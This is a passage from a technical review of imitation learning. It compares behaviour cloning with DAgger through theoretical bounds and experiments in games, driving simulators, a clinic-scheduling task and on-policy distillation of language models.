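The log-loss result also depends on parameter sharing, which means using the same parameters at every step of the run. If each of the 100 steps has its own policy, with ln M = 10 for each, the total ln M is 1,000. The cloning bound then returns to 100,000/n, while DAgger's stays at 1,000/n. In 2020 and 2021, Rajaraman and colleagues had already established this gap for small tasks where the learner keeps a separate table of actions for every step. In those tasks, the number of demonstrations needed to learn from recordings grows as T², and interaction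 reduces this to uT. Almost all practical systems share parameters, so we can infer little about them from this gap.

An expert who acts partly at random is harder to copy because the learner has to estimate probabilities. The worst-case gap between the learner's performance and the expert's is then about T√((ln M)/n), and the number of demonstrations needed rises from the 200 in the table to 4,000. The same lower bound applies to interactive methods. If no single action changes the total for the rest of the run by more than 1 in either direction, the number needed falls to about 310.

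The paper tests its prediction by cloning neural-network experts at horizons from 50 to 500 steps, with rewards rescaled so that longer runs do not count for more. On Walker2d and on BeamRider, an Atari shooting game, the gap between learner and expert did not widen noticeably as the horizon grew, and on BeamRider it narrowed a little. Each learner had the same network architecture as its expert, which guaranteed that the expert was realizable.

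Longer horizons did hurt performance in two other tasks, slightly for a simulated car avoiding obstacles and more for a language model closing brackets in the right order. In both tasks, the expert's network became more complex as the horizon grew, which the theory accounts for through ln M. None of these experiments included DAgger, so they support the claim about the horizon but do not show how the two methods compare.

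### Continuous actions

The argument about the first disagreement fails for continuous actions such as steering angles and motor torques. If the expert steers 2.00 degrees and the learner steers 2.01, they disagree, and a mismatch like this will occur at the first step of every run. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives the example of learning a function on an interval. From n exact samples, a learner can reduce its average error to about 1/n without ever matching the function exactly at a new point. Rounding the actions would make exact agreement possible, but the rounding errors can grow over the run.

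Simchowitz and colleagues then consider systems that seem to tolerate errors. These systems are exponentially stable, so the effect of a disturbance shrinks exponentially with time, both when nobody controls the system and when the expert does. The expert is deterministic and smooth, so its action changes gradually with the state. The learner doesn't know how the system responds to actions.

Even here, there are tasks on which every "simple" learned policy does badly. A simple policy is smooth and has no memory, and any random noise in its actions has the same distribution in every state. On a task of T steps, the error of such a policy when it acts is at least proportional to 1.05^T times the error achievable on the expert's states, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

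The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations but need opposite corrections. Near the target, the state has two coordinates, p and q, and p is always zero in the demonstrations. In both systems q pushes on p, and the expert's action cancels that push. A learner that copies the expert cancels it too. But without control, the first system is stable because p and q interact. Once the push is cancelled, p no longer depends on q, and how it changes depends on how the learner responds to a nonzero p, which it has never seen.

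Suppose the learner adds a × p to p's next value. For one setting of the construction, each step then multiplies p by 1.5 + a in the first system and by a − 0.875 in the second.

| Learner's response a | Multiplier in system 1 | Multiplier in system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 (the expert's in system 1) | 0 | −2.375 |
| 0.875 (the expert's in system 2) | 2.375 | 0 |
| −0.3125 (best compromise) | 1.1875 | −1.1875 |

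Each expert removes a deviation in one step in its own system but would more than double it in the other. The best compromise still multiplies the deviation by almost 1.19 each step, so a deviation of 0.001 grows to about 0.97 in 40 steps. The first deviation arises in runs that start in another region, where the expert's action takes the system to exactly p = 0. That action is a complicated function that the learner can only approximate, so the learner narrowly misses p = 0.

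Doing nothing would keep both systems stable, but it would not imitate the expert. A single expert query at a nonzero p would show which of the two experts the learner should imitate, because they push in opposite directions. The recordings cannot show this, however cleverly they are used. The result applies to every method that learns only from demonstrations and returns a simple policy, even if the method knows the cost function. It does not apply to a learner that knows the system's equations, because that learner could reject any policy that made the system unstable.

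The conclusion is stronger when the system is unstable without control. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error can then grow as 2^T, a factor of about a thousand in ten steps, and that no method working from demonstrations alone can prevent this, even if the policy has a memory, changes abruptly or chooses at random. Their construction needs a state with at least about 43 dimensions for T = 100.

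### Ways around the exponential bound

In stable systems, a policy that is not simple may avoid this problem. In a one-dimensional example, the next state is either 2x or −2x plus the learner's action, where x is the current state and the learner does not know which sign applies. A fixed rule with action kx multiplies the state by k + 2 or k − 2, and at least one of these has a size of 2 or more. A policy that alternates between −2x and +2x brings the state to zero within two steps and keeps it there, though in the worst case the state first grows fourfold. Choosing between the two actions at random also works in most runs, since each step has an even chance of reaching zero. A policy with memory can work out the sign from the first response.

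These strategies resemble two techniques that are popular in robotics. Action chunking means predicting several actions at once and carrying them out without looking at the state in between. A diffusion policy produces an action by refining random noise in stages, so its randomness can differ from state to state. Researchers usually justify such policies by the need to copy experts who perform a task in several ways, but Simchowitz and colleagues suggest that these policies may also help when the expert always does the same thing.

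They tested this in simulation on the stable system from their proof. With ordinary cloning using squared error, the policy performed worse as training went on, even though its loss on held-out demonstrations fell. Diffusion policies did better, and executing chunks of four or eight actions improved them further. Over long runs, purely random actions beat every learned policy that chose one action at a time. The random actions caused larger errors at the start, but the system's stability stopped these from accumulating. Since the researchers designed this system to defeat cloning, the results show that the failure can happen but don't measure how often it does.

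Better data can also limit how fast error grows. If the expert's states are spread smoothly over a region, for instance because random disturbances push the expert around, cloning a stabilising expert with a smooth policy keeps error growth polynomial in the horizon, even if the system is unstable without control. In the two-system example, such data would include nonzero values of p and the expert's response to them. This spread of states plays the same role as a finite C in the Goldilocks regime.

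### Learning what the expert values

A learner with a limited model may not need to copy everything the expert does. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* gives a two-step example in which the expert's first decision is extremely complicated but its second is simple. Cloning has to learn the first decision, while DAgger can get it wrong and learn the correction at the second step, an advantage that doesn't depend on a long horizon.

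*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for learners that can represent the expert's value function but not its policy. The value function is the Q(s, a) from DAgger's proof, with rewards in place of costs, and it can be much simpler than the policy. Suppose a warehouse robot can pass a pillar equally well on either side, and the expert's choice depends on an irrelevant detail of the camera image. A policy that copies the expert must learn this habit, but the value function gives both sides the same value. For one family of tasks with irrelevant noise in the observations, Viano and colleagues prove that a set of policies containing every possible expert must be exponentially large, while a two-dimensional family of value functions is enough.

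Their algorithm, OVI (On-Policy Value-Based Imitation Learning), trains one step of the run at a time, as forward training does. For step h it works as follows:

1. Run the finished policies for steps 1 to h − 1 many times, and ask the expert for its action in each state reached at step h.
2. Start with a policy that chooses every action with equal probability.
3. Among the candidate value functions, find the one under which the expert's actions have the largest advantage over the current policy's.
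4. Multiply the probability of each action by exp(ηQ), where Q is the value of that action and η is a small step size, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for K rounds, and use the average of the K policies for step h.

Suppose the expert goes left in some state, and the chosen value function gives 1 to left and 0 to right. With η = 1, the probability of going left rises from 0.50 to 0.73 after one round and to 0.88 after two. If all the candidates gave both actions the same value, the expert would have no advantage and the policy would not change.

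The method works because the gap in reward between expert and learner equals the expert's advantage under the true value function, summed over the states the learner reaches. The true function is one of the candidates, so if this sum is small even for the candidate that makes it largest, it is also small for the true function.

The guarantee depends on the number of candidate value functions and not on how complicated the expert's policy is, but it requires too many expert queries to be practical. If T = 100, the total reward is at most 1, there are two actions and the logarithm of the number of value functions is 10, then coming within 0.1 of the expert's reward takes about 7 × 10¹⁴ queries by the main theorem, ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors. A variant called OVI+ reduces this to about a billion.

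### Why recordings are not enough for this

Viano and colleagues also prove that learning from recordings cannot match this in general. For example, a building's entrance might lead to two rooms. Every exit from the left room is safe, but only one of the right room's two exits is, and the expert knows which. Both rooms are equally good for the expert, who always happens to go left. A learner that knows only how good each room is for the expert has no reason to prefer either. It goes right half the time and then guesses the wrong exit half the time, so it fails in a quarter of its runs. More demonstrations do not help, because none of them shows the right room, but one expert query there would reveal the safe exit.

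Here the learner could copy the expert's habit of going left. But if the building had a million entrances and the expert had an arbitrary preference at each, the learner would need a demonstration for nearly every entrance. Similarly, the theorem shows that even with a horizon of two and two candidate value functions, any method that uses only recordings may need a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of states.

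Rewards identify the good states but not the actions that lead to them. Viano and colleagues prove that a learner that knows only the rewards may need a number of runs proportional to the number of states, even if it can ask an expert.

Their experiment varied the size of the learner's network in four small control tasks, including CartPole and Acrobot (swinging up a two-link pendulum). The expert's network had two layers of 64 units, while the learners' layers had between 2 and 64. Methods without interaction received 10 expert runs, interactive methods had 10 rounds of labelling, and the researchers repeated everything with 50 random seeds. At full size, cloning and DAgger both performed well in all four tasks. Both got worse as the network shrank, while OVI performed best across the range of sizes and still did well with 2 units per layer. SPOIL, which uses value functions but no interaction,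 generally declined faster than OVI.

Asking the expert was not enough, since DAgger did so too and its performance still declined. The comparison favours combining queries with value functions, though only on small tasks. The experiments also included a simplified OVI with one policy for all steps, which the theorem does not cover. In a separate artificial task, OVI approached the expert's reward much faster than DAgger did, but its runs remained as unlike the expert's as they had been at the start. This would be a drawback wherever people want the learner to behave like the expert as well as match its results.

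Unreliable demonstrations may be another reason to ask an expert. Viano and colleagues describe a 2026 result by Sriraman and colleagues for demonstrations in which some actions come from a different policy. Methods that fit a policy to such demonstrations can need exponentially many of them, but an interactive method avoids this.

### How the results fit together

The log-loss theorem and the exponential lower bound, which appear to contradict each other most directly, cover different sets of policies. The log-loss bound contains ln M, where M is the number of candidate policies. When M is finite, the bound holds even for continuous actions, because enough demonstrations will single out the right candidate. The exponential bound concerns sets of smooth functions so rich that no finite number of samples identifies the expert exactly. For these sets M is infinite, so the log-loss bound gives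 no information.

The log-loss theorem assumes that the expert is realizable. Viano and colleagues drop that assumption, so their results do not conflict with the theorem either. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* itself notes that the factor of T can reappear when the best available policy still makes errors on the expert's states.

| Source | Deciding assumption | Demonstrations alone | With expert queries |
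|---|---|---|---|
| *Feedback in Imitation Learning* | Expert not realizable, but data cover the learner's states | Extra cost up to TCue | Up to uTe |
| *Feedback in Imitation Learning* | Expert not realizable, and data miss some of those states | Up to T²e | Up to uTe |
| *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* | Expert realizable, parameters shared across steps | About R(ln M)/n | No general gain |
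| *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* | Expert realizable, separate parameters for each step | Grows as T² | Grows as uT |
| Simchowitz and colleagues | Continuous actions, stable but unknown system, narrow data, simple policy | Can grow as 1.05^T | Not analysed; one query settles the two-system example |
| Simchowitz and colleagues | As above, but system unstable without control | Can grow as 2^T for any policy | Not analysed |
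| Viano and colleagues | Learner can represent only the expert's value function | May need a demonstration for nearly every state | OVI succeeds |

### What the bounds cannot tell about a particular task

An engineer would have to know which row of the table applies in order to use it, and that depends on quantities that are hard to observe. Nobody can check directly whether a network can represent a human driver's policy. The coverage ratio C depends on which states the learner visits, and these are unknown until it runs.

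One indirect sign is how the learner's performance changes with more data, though measuring this still requires letting the learner act. If the expert is deterministic and realizable and the log-loss bound describes the task well, doubling the demonstrations should roughly halve the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's. If performance levels off below the expert's, the model or its inputs are probably inadequate. Bagnell's racing learner levelled off this way, presumably because a linear model could not reproduce a person's steering exactly.

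The regime also depends partly on the engineer's choices. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* repeated experiments in which others had reported poor results from cloning, and obtained reasonable ones with better optimisation and different models. Conversely, Viano and colleagues made CartPole hard for cloning by shrinking the network. A larger model or an extra sensor may therefore remove the need for an expert on a task that seemed to require one.

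Lower bounds prove that bad tasks exist, but not that a given task is one of them. Although Walker2d has continuous actions, cloning came close to the expert at every horizon tested. Similarly, the theorem that interaction brings no general gain rules out an improvement on all tasks at once, but interaction could still help a lot on a particular task. Upper bounds can overstate how much labelling is needed. The bound for OVI+ is a billion queries, while a simplified OVI needed ten rounds of labelling in practice.

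The bounds also count every run equally. In the earlier table, DAgger and log-loss cloning both need 200 runs, but the runs for cloning are ordinary demonstrations. A policy still in training controls nearly all of DAgger's runs, and the expert has to give 100 answers for each run.

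## Experiments in games and simulators, with mostly machine experts

Most experiments with DAgger have used a program as the expert, usually in a game or simulator where a failed run does no harm. A program can label every state of every run far more easily than a person can. Even under these favourable conditions, DAgger's advantage over behavioural cloning ranges from decisive to nonexistent.

### The 2011 experiments

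Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two games and a reading task. In Super Tux Kart, the learner steered a kart at fixed speed around a track floating in space, and could fall off at any point. A human expert gave the correct joystick position for each image. The learner was a linear function of the colours in a 25 × 19 pixel version of the screen, and it updated the steering five times a second. Each of the 20 rounds added one lap of data, or about 1,000 labelled images.

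As in Bagnell's racing example, training on more laps did not improve cloning, because the person's laps were nearly all alike. With SMILe, an earlier method that picks one of its policies at random at every step, the learner still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, the learner almost never fell after five rounds, and never after 15.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and exactly simulate the consequences of each action. The learner received only features of the last four screens and a few facts about Mario and his recent actions. It decided five times a second which of four buttons to press. The score was the average distance covered in randomly generated stages about 4,250 units long.

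The learner trained by behavior cloning often got Mario stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumped from a good distance away, so its demonstrations never showed Mario right next to an obstacle, and adding more demonstrations did not help. DAgger's learner also got stuck in early rounds, but the dataset then included the actions the planner chose for those states, and the learner learned to get free. It reached 2,980 units, about 70% of a stage.

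The result rose slightly, to 3,030, when the planner made half the decisions in round 2, a quarter in round 3 and so on. Ross and colleagues suggest that without this help the early rounds produced too many copies of the same stuck position. When the planner's share shrank by only a tenth per round, learning was much slower and had not levelled off after 20 rounds.

The third task was to read handwritten words letter by letter, using the program's guess at one letter as a clue to the next. The correct spelling served as the expert. A program that ignored the previous letter got 82% of letters right. Training with the correct previous letter raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger, which trained with the program's own guesses instead, reached 85.5%. The gain was small, but errors had little room to compound, because a wrong guess changes only the 26 inputs that encode the previous letter and not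 the 128 pixels of the next one.

### Why use a program as the expert?

A program acting as the expert can label any state, including those no competent player would reach. The simulation can pause while the program computes, and the program normally gives the same answer for the same state, so its labels are consistent. It can also label many states without tiring. The Mario experiment collected 5,000 labelled states in each of 20 rounds, more than five hours of play in total.

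Researchers usually train a copy of such a program because the original is too slow to run when the system is in use, or because it depends on information that only the training set-up provides. The Mario planner, for instance, needs information about the game that is not shown on the screen.

*Agile Autonomous Driving using End-to-End Deep Imitation Learning* (Pan, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to a real vehicle, a 22-kilogram, one-fifth-scale car that raced around a dirt track. The expert was a model predictive controller. Fifty times a second, it used a model of the car to plan the next two seconds of driving, then carried out only the first command of the plan. It needed a satellite positioning receiver and motion sensors that together cost more than $6,000. The learner was a neural network with a camera and wheel-speed sensors that cost less than $500. A test run lasted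 one minute, or 3,000 decisions.

| Training samples | Cloning: share of run completed | Cloning: average speed | DAgger: share of run completed | DAgger: average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 100% | 4.97 m/s | (starts from the cloned policy) | |
| 6,000 | 51% | 6.02 m/s | 100% | 6.02 m/s |
| 9,000 | 53% | 5.79 m/s | 100% | 5.89 m/s |
| 12,000 | 69% | 5.95 m/s | 100% | 6.07 m/s |

The expert averaged 6.05 metres per second. The first cloned policy finished its runs only because it drove slowly. Policies cloned from more data matched the expert's speed but did not steer well enough to avoid crashing at that speed, and one crashed at a part of the boundary that the expert had rarely approached. Since both methods had the same amount of data in each row, the difference must come from which states the data covered or from chance, which is hard to exclude with three test runs per policy.

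This procedure was also gentler than pure DAgger, because the expert made 60%, 36% and 21% of the decisions in the three rounds. Even in the last round, it issued about ten of the 50 commands each second. These shares are far above 1/T, here 1/3,000, so the bound on how far mixed runs differ from the learner's own is uninformative. Pan and colleagues credit the mixing with the steady improvement from round to round. They also stopped any run that was about to crash and left it out of the data, which removed some of the states in which the learner most needed advice.

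They intervened, and lined the track with soft plastic tubes, because one poor decision could damage the car and lead to weeks of repairs. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) describes a more automatic solution for another physical racing car, also with a predictive controller as the expert. A safety filter checks the learner's commands and changes them when they would endanger the car, so DAgger can run without a person standing by. However, the dataset then contains the states that the learner and the filter reach together. If the learner is later used without the filter, it will reach some states that it was not trained on.

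A machine expert also requires someone to define good driving as a cost function. In *Deep AutoRally*, Pan, Cheng and colleagues could not easily do this for a task in which the car had to avoid obstacles using only camera images. They used a human driver instead, and preferred ordinary demonstrations to DAgger because people need to feel the car respond to choose good actions.

### More answers can make a policy worse

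In *Exploring Data Aggregation in Policy Learning for Vision-based Urban Autonomous Driving*, Prakash, Behl and colleagues (2020) tested DAgger in the CARLA simulator, on streets crowded with cars and pedestrians. They first trained the network on ten hours of expert driving. In each round, the network drove for about 15 hours, and the expert labelled the states it reached.

Plain DAgger completed 46% of trips after the first and second rounds, but only 36% after the third, even in the town and weather it had trained in. Prakash and colleagues explain that most of the new data showed the car driving straight in its lane. The share of rare, dangerous moments did not grow with the dataset, and the policy never learned to react to them. DAgger's training also penalizes failing to brake for a pedestrian no more than an equally large error on an empty road.

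The researchers made two changes. First, they kept only critical states, which they identified by a large gap between the learner's braking and the expert's. This reduced the first round's 15 hours of data to about two. Second, they held the dataset at ten hours by deleting randomly chosen demonstrations as new data arrived. A further version started from demonstrations in which the researchers had disturbed the steering.

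| Method | Trips completed after rounds 1, 2 and 3 | New weather, after round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger | 46%, 46%, 36% | 38% |
| Critical states only | 47%, 50%, 57% | 27% |
| Critical states, fixed dataset size | 47%, 60%, 58% | 54% |
| The same, with disturbed demonstrations | 47%, 63%, 63% | 60% |

The expert completed only 71% of trips in the training conditions, because other road users behaved erratically and sometimes blocked the road. The best version therefore came fairly close to the most that imitation could achieve. Plain DAgger did no better than cloning from the disturbed demonstrations, which needs no expert queries.

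Results also vary between training runs. Prakash and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds and tested the policies in a new town with new weather. Policies cloned from the disturbed demonstrations completed 14.6% of trips on average. Three rounds of plain DAgger raised this to 17.8%, but the 3.2-point gain is smaller than the standard deviation between seeds, which was 3.6 points. Their full method reached 27.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points.

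### Experts that see too much

A privileged expert sees information the learner will not have. The Mario planner, the racing controller and many other machine experts are privileged. The danger is that their answers may depend on that information, as with the driver who checks a mirror when the learner has only a forward camera.

*RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) points out that the learner's error cannot fall to zero if the expert acts differently in two states that look identical to the learner. For example, if the two states are equally common and the expert goes left in one and right in the other, a learner that chooses left or right will be wrong in half of these cases. A learner that instead predicts a steering angle and trains on squared error will learn the average and go straight ahead, which may be worse than turning either way.

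A privileged expert may also never demonstrate how to obtain the information the learner lacks. Mammadov and colleagues use a grid in which an agent must reach a goal without touching obstacles. The expert sees every neighbouring cell, so it walks to the goal without turning. The learner sees only the three cells in front of it and has to turn to look around, but the expert never gives turning as the correct action.

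They solve this by changing the expert. They train it by reinforcement learning but let it act only on a representation that the learner can also compute from its own observations, so the expert has to find a way of doing the task that the learner can copy. This requires an expert that the designers can retrain, which rules out people and finished controllers. Another approach is to give the learner more information. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026), which trains a robot to retrieve objects from a pile, adds a memory of past observations and a plan made before the robot starts to move.

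Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, measured how much the choice of expert matters. In their simulated clinic, about 100 patients call one after another, and the learner must assign each to one of four physicians or turn the patient away. The penalty is 200 for rejecting an urgent patient and 50 for rejecting any other. Urgent patients tend to call late, so the learner has to hold places for them.

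The most privileged expert knew every future call. Another planned for a single forecast of those calls, and the rest planned for 5, 15 or 30 randomly sampled futures. Every learner trained on 4,000 simulated sessions, or about 400,000 labelled decisions. Training used either demonstrations alone or 400 rounds of DAgger.

| Expert | Average cost, demonstrations | Average cost, DAgger | Training time, demonstrations | Training time, DAgger |
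|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows all future calls | 2,137 | 1,957 | 0.5 hours | 13.5 hours |
| One forecast | 1,962 | 1,943 | 1 hour | 18.3 hours |
| 5 sampled futures | 1,758 | 1,748 | 3.8 hours | 17.0 hours |
| 30 sampled futures | 1,679 | 1,674 | 23.7 hours | 45.2 hours |

DAgger reduced the cost by about 8% with the all-knowing expert and by less than 1% with the others. The all-knowing expert hardly ever runs out of places for urgent patients, so its demonstrations include few examples of what to do when places are short. The learner often runs short because it lacks foresight. Experts without foresight run short too, so their demonstrations already include such examples.

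Replacing the all-knowing expert helped more than querying it. Training on demonstrations from the expert with five sampled futures gave a cost 18% lower than training on those from the all-knowing expert, and took less than four hours. DAgger with the all-knowing expert took more than three times as long and ended with a higher cost. The expert spent much of that time answering queries. When it is in control, it solves the problem once for a whole session, but once the learner departs from the plan, it has to solve the problem again at each new state.

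### When the learner can copy everything

In other experiments the expert had no such advantage, and the researchers varied the learner. Laskey and colleagues generated 100 random grid worlds of 15 × 15 cells, each with one goal and about 18 penalty cells. A robot had 30 steps to reach the goal and stay there, and each move had a 0.16 probability of taking it to the wrong neighbouring cell. The expert was a program that had computed the best action for every cell.

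When the learner was a linear classifier, DAgger clearly beat cloning, though neither matched the expert. When the learner was a decision tree up to 100 levels deep, both methods reached the expert's performance at the same rate. This was still true when the researchers replaced each label with a random one with probability 0.3, although both methods then needed more data. A tree of that size can store a separate action for each of the 225 cells. The random actions probably also helped cloning, because they pushed the expert off its route and the demonstrations then included recoveries.

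Laskey and colleagues also built a task in which DAgger does worse than cloning even though the expert is a flawless program. A simulated object has to reach a target, and in a distant region it becomes four times as heavy. The expert applies one linear rule in the normal region and another in the heavy one, while the learner can represent only one linear rule. The demonstrations stay in the normal region, so cloning learns the rule for it and matches the expert. DAgger's early policies stray into the heavy region, where the expert labels the states they reach. The learner then has to fit a single rule to data from both regions, and it never matches the expert.

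Cloning's good scores on the control benchmarks in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* fit the same pattern. The learners for the simulated robots had two layers of 512 units, which was enough to represent their experts. The table compares these scores with those of learners that also received their own previous action as input. Higher scores are better, even when they are negative.

| Task | Expert | Cloning | Cloning with previous action |
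|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −71.7 | −78.4 | −80.0 |
| MountainCar | −99.6 | −107.8 | −105.4 |
| Reacher | −4.4 | −4.9 | −4.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,515 | 4,388 | 4,338 |
| Walker2d | 5,496 | 5,349 | 4,451 |
| Ant | 4,186 | 3,353 | 2,919 |

The extra input made little difference in most tasks. On Walker2d, the average fell by 17% and the spread between runs more than doubled. This may be a mild form of the tendency to repeat the last action, which causes problems in driving. The paper calls for harder benchmarks in which the learner cannot represent the expert exactly. It also recommends comparing new methods with carefully tuned versions of both cloning and DAgger, because almost any method looks good compared with a random policy.

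*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) used several of the same tasks with much weaker learners. The researchers wanted policies that a person could read, so they trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate large neural networks. These were linear rules, decision trees with 4 to 128 nodes and tiny neural networks. With the same number of labelled states (50,000 or 100,000), DAgger did better than cloning on both classic control tasks such as CartPole and simulated robots such as Walker2d.

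The small programs almost always matched their experts on the classic tasks, but on average they fell short on the robots and Atari games. The best method on the Atari games was Q-DAgger, a variant that gives more weight to states where a wrong action would do more harm. Kohler and colleagues averaged their comparison over many tasks and types of program, so it does not show how small a learner must be before DAgger helps. But together with the grid-world results, it suggests that DAgger can have an advantage with one learner and make no difference with another on the same task.

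### Conditions met by design

These experiments mostly meet three of DAgger's five conditions from the start: permission to run the learner, a reachable expert and reliable labels. A simulated car can hit pedestrians during training without hurting anyone. Only the racing cars required real precautions. When the expert is a program, it is available whenever the simulation is running, and the labels are as reliable as the program.

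The games also make many mistakes recoverable. A kart that falls off the track reappears in the middle of it, and a new stage begins when Mario dies. None of these studies measured recoverability, so they provide little evidence about tasks where a single error does lasting damage. Their evidence is strongest on whether the learner can copy the expert's answers, which they varied by changing the learner's model or the expert's information.

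Experiments with machine experts cannot show whether people could do the expert's job. In the city-driving study, three rounds of labelling covered about 45 hours of driving, and a human expert would have had to spend those hours turning a wheel that did not control the car. At ten seconds per decision, a person would need about 1,100 hours to give the 400,000 answers in the clinic study.

Super Tux Kart is the exception, because a person provided the labels. Twenty laps took a little over an hour, and the person only had to judge how far to steer. That is much easier than most tasks people would want to teach a robot. When Laskey and colleagues asked ten people to label a real robot's runs, DAgger did worse than plain demonstrations.

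## Language models taught on their own outputs by other models

Machine experts also train language models. The learner is usually a small model, called the student, and the expert is a larger one, called the teacher. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the recent models trained this way.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Lin, Wohlwend and colleagues (2020), in *Autoregressive Knowledge Distillation through Imitation Learning*, treat this as a sequence of decisions. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is added to the text. The horizon is the length of the answer, which can be thousands of tokens when a model reasons at length.

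### Exposure bias

The simplest way to pass on a teacher model's skill is to have the teacher write answers and train a student model to predict every token. Lin and colleagues point out that this is behaviour cloning. The student continues the teacher's text in training but its own text in use. This mismatch is a form of covariate shift called exposure bias. Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, measure it by taking the student's average divergence from the teacher on the student's text and subtracting the average on the teacher's text.

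The problem is easy to see in heavily compressed models. In *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) stored the weights of small models in fewer than three bits each instead of 16, then repaired the damage by training the models to match a teacher's probabilities on fixed text. Across six models, the repaired versions kept 86% of the original score on questions that required no writing, but they kept less as answers got longer: 56 to 59% at about 130 tokens, 27% at about 410 and 16% at about 3,200.

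The tasks with longer answers are also harder, so length may not be the only cause. But the failures looked like compounding error. One compressed model ended 70% of its answers to a set of maths problems in a repeating loop, compared with 12% for the original model. Further training on its own text cut this to 17% and raised accuracy from 10.4% to 24.2%, close to the original's 27.2%. That training also rewarded correct answers, so the teacher may not account for all of the improvement.

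### How on-policy distillation works

On-policy distillation trains the student on text that it has written itself. Each training step has four parts:

1. The student writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The teacher processes each answer and computes, at every position, the probability of each possible next token. It writes nothing, so it can handle all positions at once.
3. The training program measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's at each position, and adds up the results.
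4. The program adjusts the student's parameters to reduce this sum, and the student writes new answers.

Let p be the student's probabilities and q the teacher's. Let y be an answer of T tokens by the student, and sₜ the prompt plus the first t − 1 tokens of y. The loss is

L = E_{y∼p} [ Σₜ D(p(·|sₜ), q(·|sₜ)) ],

where D is a divergence, a number that is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The usual choices are two versions of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, each a sum over all tokens v:

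- forward KL = Σ q(v) ln(q(v)/p(v))
- reverse KL = Σ p(v) ln(p(v)/q(v))

Suppose a student is solving 3x + 6 = 12 and has written "First, we". Subtracting 6 and dividing by 3 are both good first steps, but multiplying is a mistake. The table compares two possible students with the same teacher.

| | "subtract" | "divide" | "multiply" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | – | – |
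| Student A | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |
| Student B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.90 |

Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so student A has a high loss because it almost never divides. This loss trains a student to cover everything the teacher might write. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's own probability, so student B has a high loss because it often multiplies. The student learns to favour tokens to which the teacher gives high probability, even if it loses some good alternatives.

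Comparing whole distributions takes a lot of memory. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) gives the example of a 1,024-token answer and a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, which means over 150 million probabilities for each model. Many systems instead use only the token the student wrote and give it a reward of ln(q/p). Student B would receive +0.49 for "subtract" or "divide" and −3.00 for "multiply". Its average reward is 0.6 × 0.49 − 0.4 × 3.00, or about −0.90, which is the negative of the reverse KL.

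### What it shares with DAgger

*On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a report by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, names DAgger as an inspiration. In both DAgger and on-policy distillation, the learner's own runs determine which states the expert labels. Both train the learner to match the expert at the current step and ignore what the action leads to later. Thinking Machines Lab also tried counting later tokens, but this did not improve results.

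DAgger keeps all its data, while on-policy distillation normally uses fresh text at each step. Lin and colleagues replaced the old data because a growing dataset makes every round take more compute. The labels in on-policy distillation also carry more information. An ordinary DAgger label would be a single token, but the teacher's probabilities show that "subtract" and "divide" are equally good.

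A wrong answer to a practice problem does no physical harm, so the student can act without restrictions from the start. An agent that can send emails or delete files would still need a restricted environment. The teacher is available whenever its developers can afford to run it. The remaining doubts are mainly whether the teacher's labels are reliable and whether the student can copy them. A student much smaller than its teacher may be unable to represent the teacher's policy, the case OVI was designed for.

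### From scheduled sampling to large models

Bengio and colleagues proposed scheduled sampling in 2015 as an early remedy for exposure bias. During training, it replaces some words of a reference text with the model's own predictions. Lin and colleagues explain that this method is weak because, without an expert to consult, it has no proper target once the text has changed. Suppose the reference is "She went home by train" and the model writes "took" instead of "went". If the next target is still "home", the model learns to write "She took home".

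Lin and colleagues used a teacher model to supply the missing target. They first checked whether the teacher, a strong translation model, could continue partial translations by the student, a weaker one. On BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, the teacher alone scored 33.8 and the student alone 28.6. When the teacher completed translations that the student had begun, the score was 31.4. The teacher could therefore improve on the student's text, but the student's earlier choices still lowered the score. Students trained with the new method scored 1.4 to 4.8 points higher on translation and summarisation measures than students trained without a teacher.

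Robert and Qader credit Agarwal and colleagues with a general version in 2023 that allows forward KL divergence, reverse KL divergence or a mixture of the two. When Agarwal and colleagues tested it on translation, summarisation and arithmetic, reverse KL gave the best performance but the least varied text.

Thinking Machines Lab applied the method to mathematical reasoning. Training on teacher-written answers to 400,000 prompts brought an 8-billion-parameter model to 60% on AIME 2024, a test of 30 competition problems. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised its score to 70%. The company did not test how many teacher-written answers it would take to reach 70% without distillation, but extrapolated from a trend that it would take about 2 million prompts. It estimates that this would need 9 times as much computation as distillation if the answers already existed, and about 30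 times as much if the teacher had to write them.

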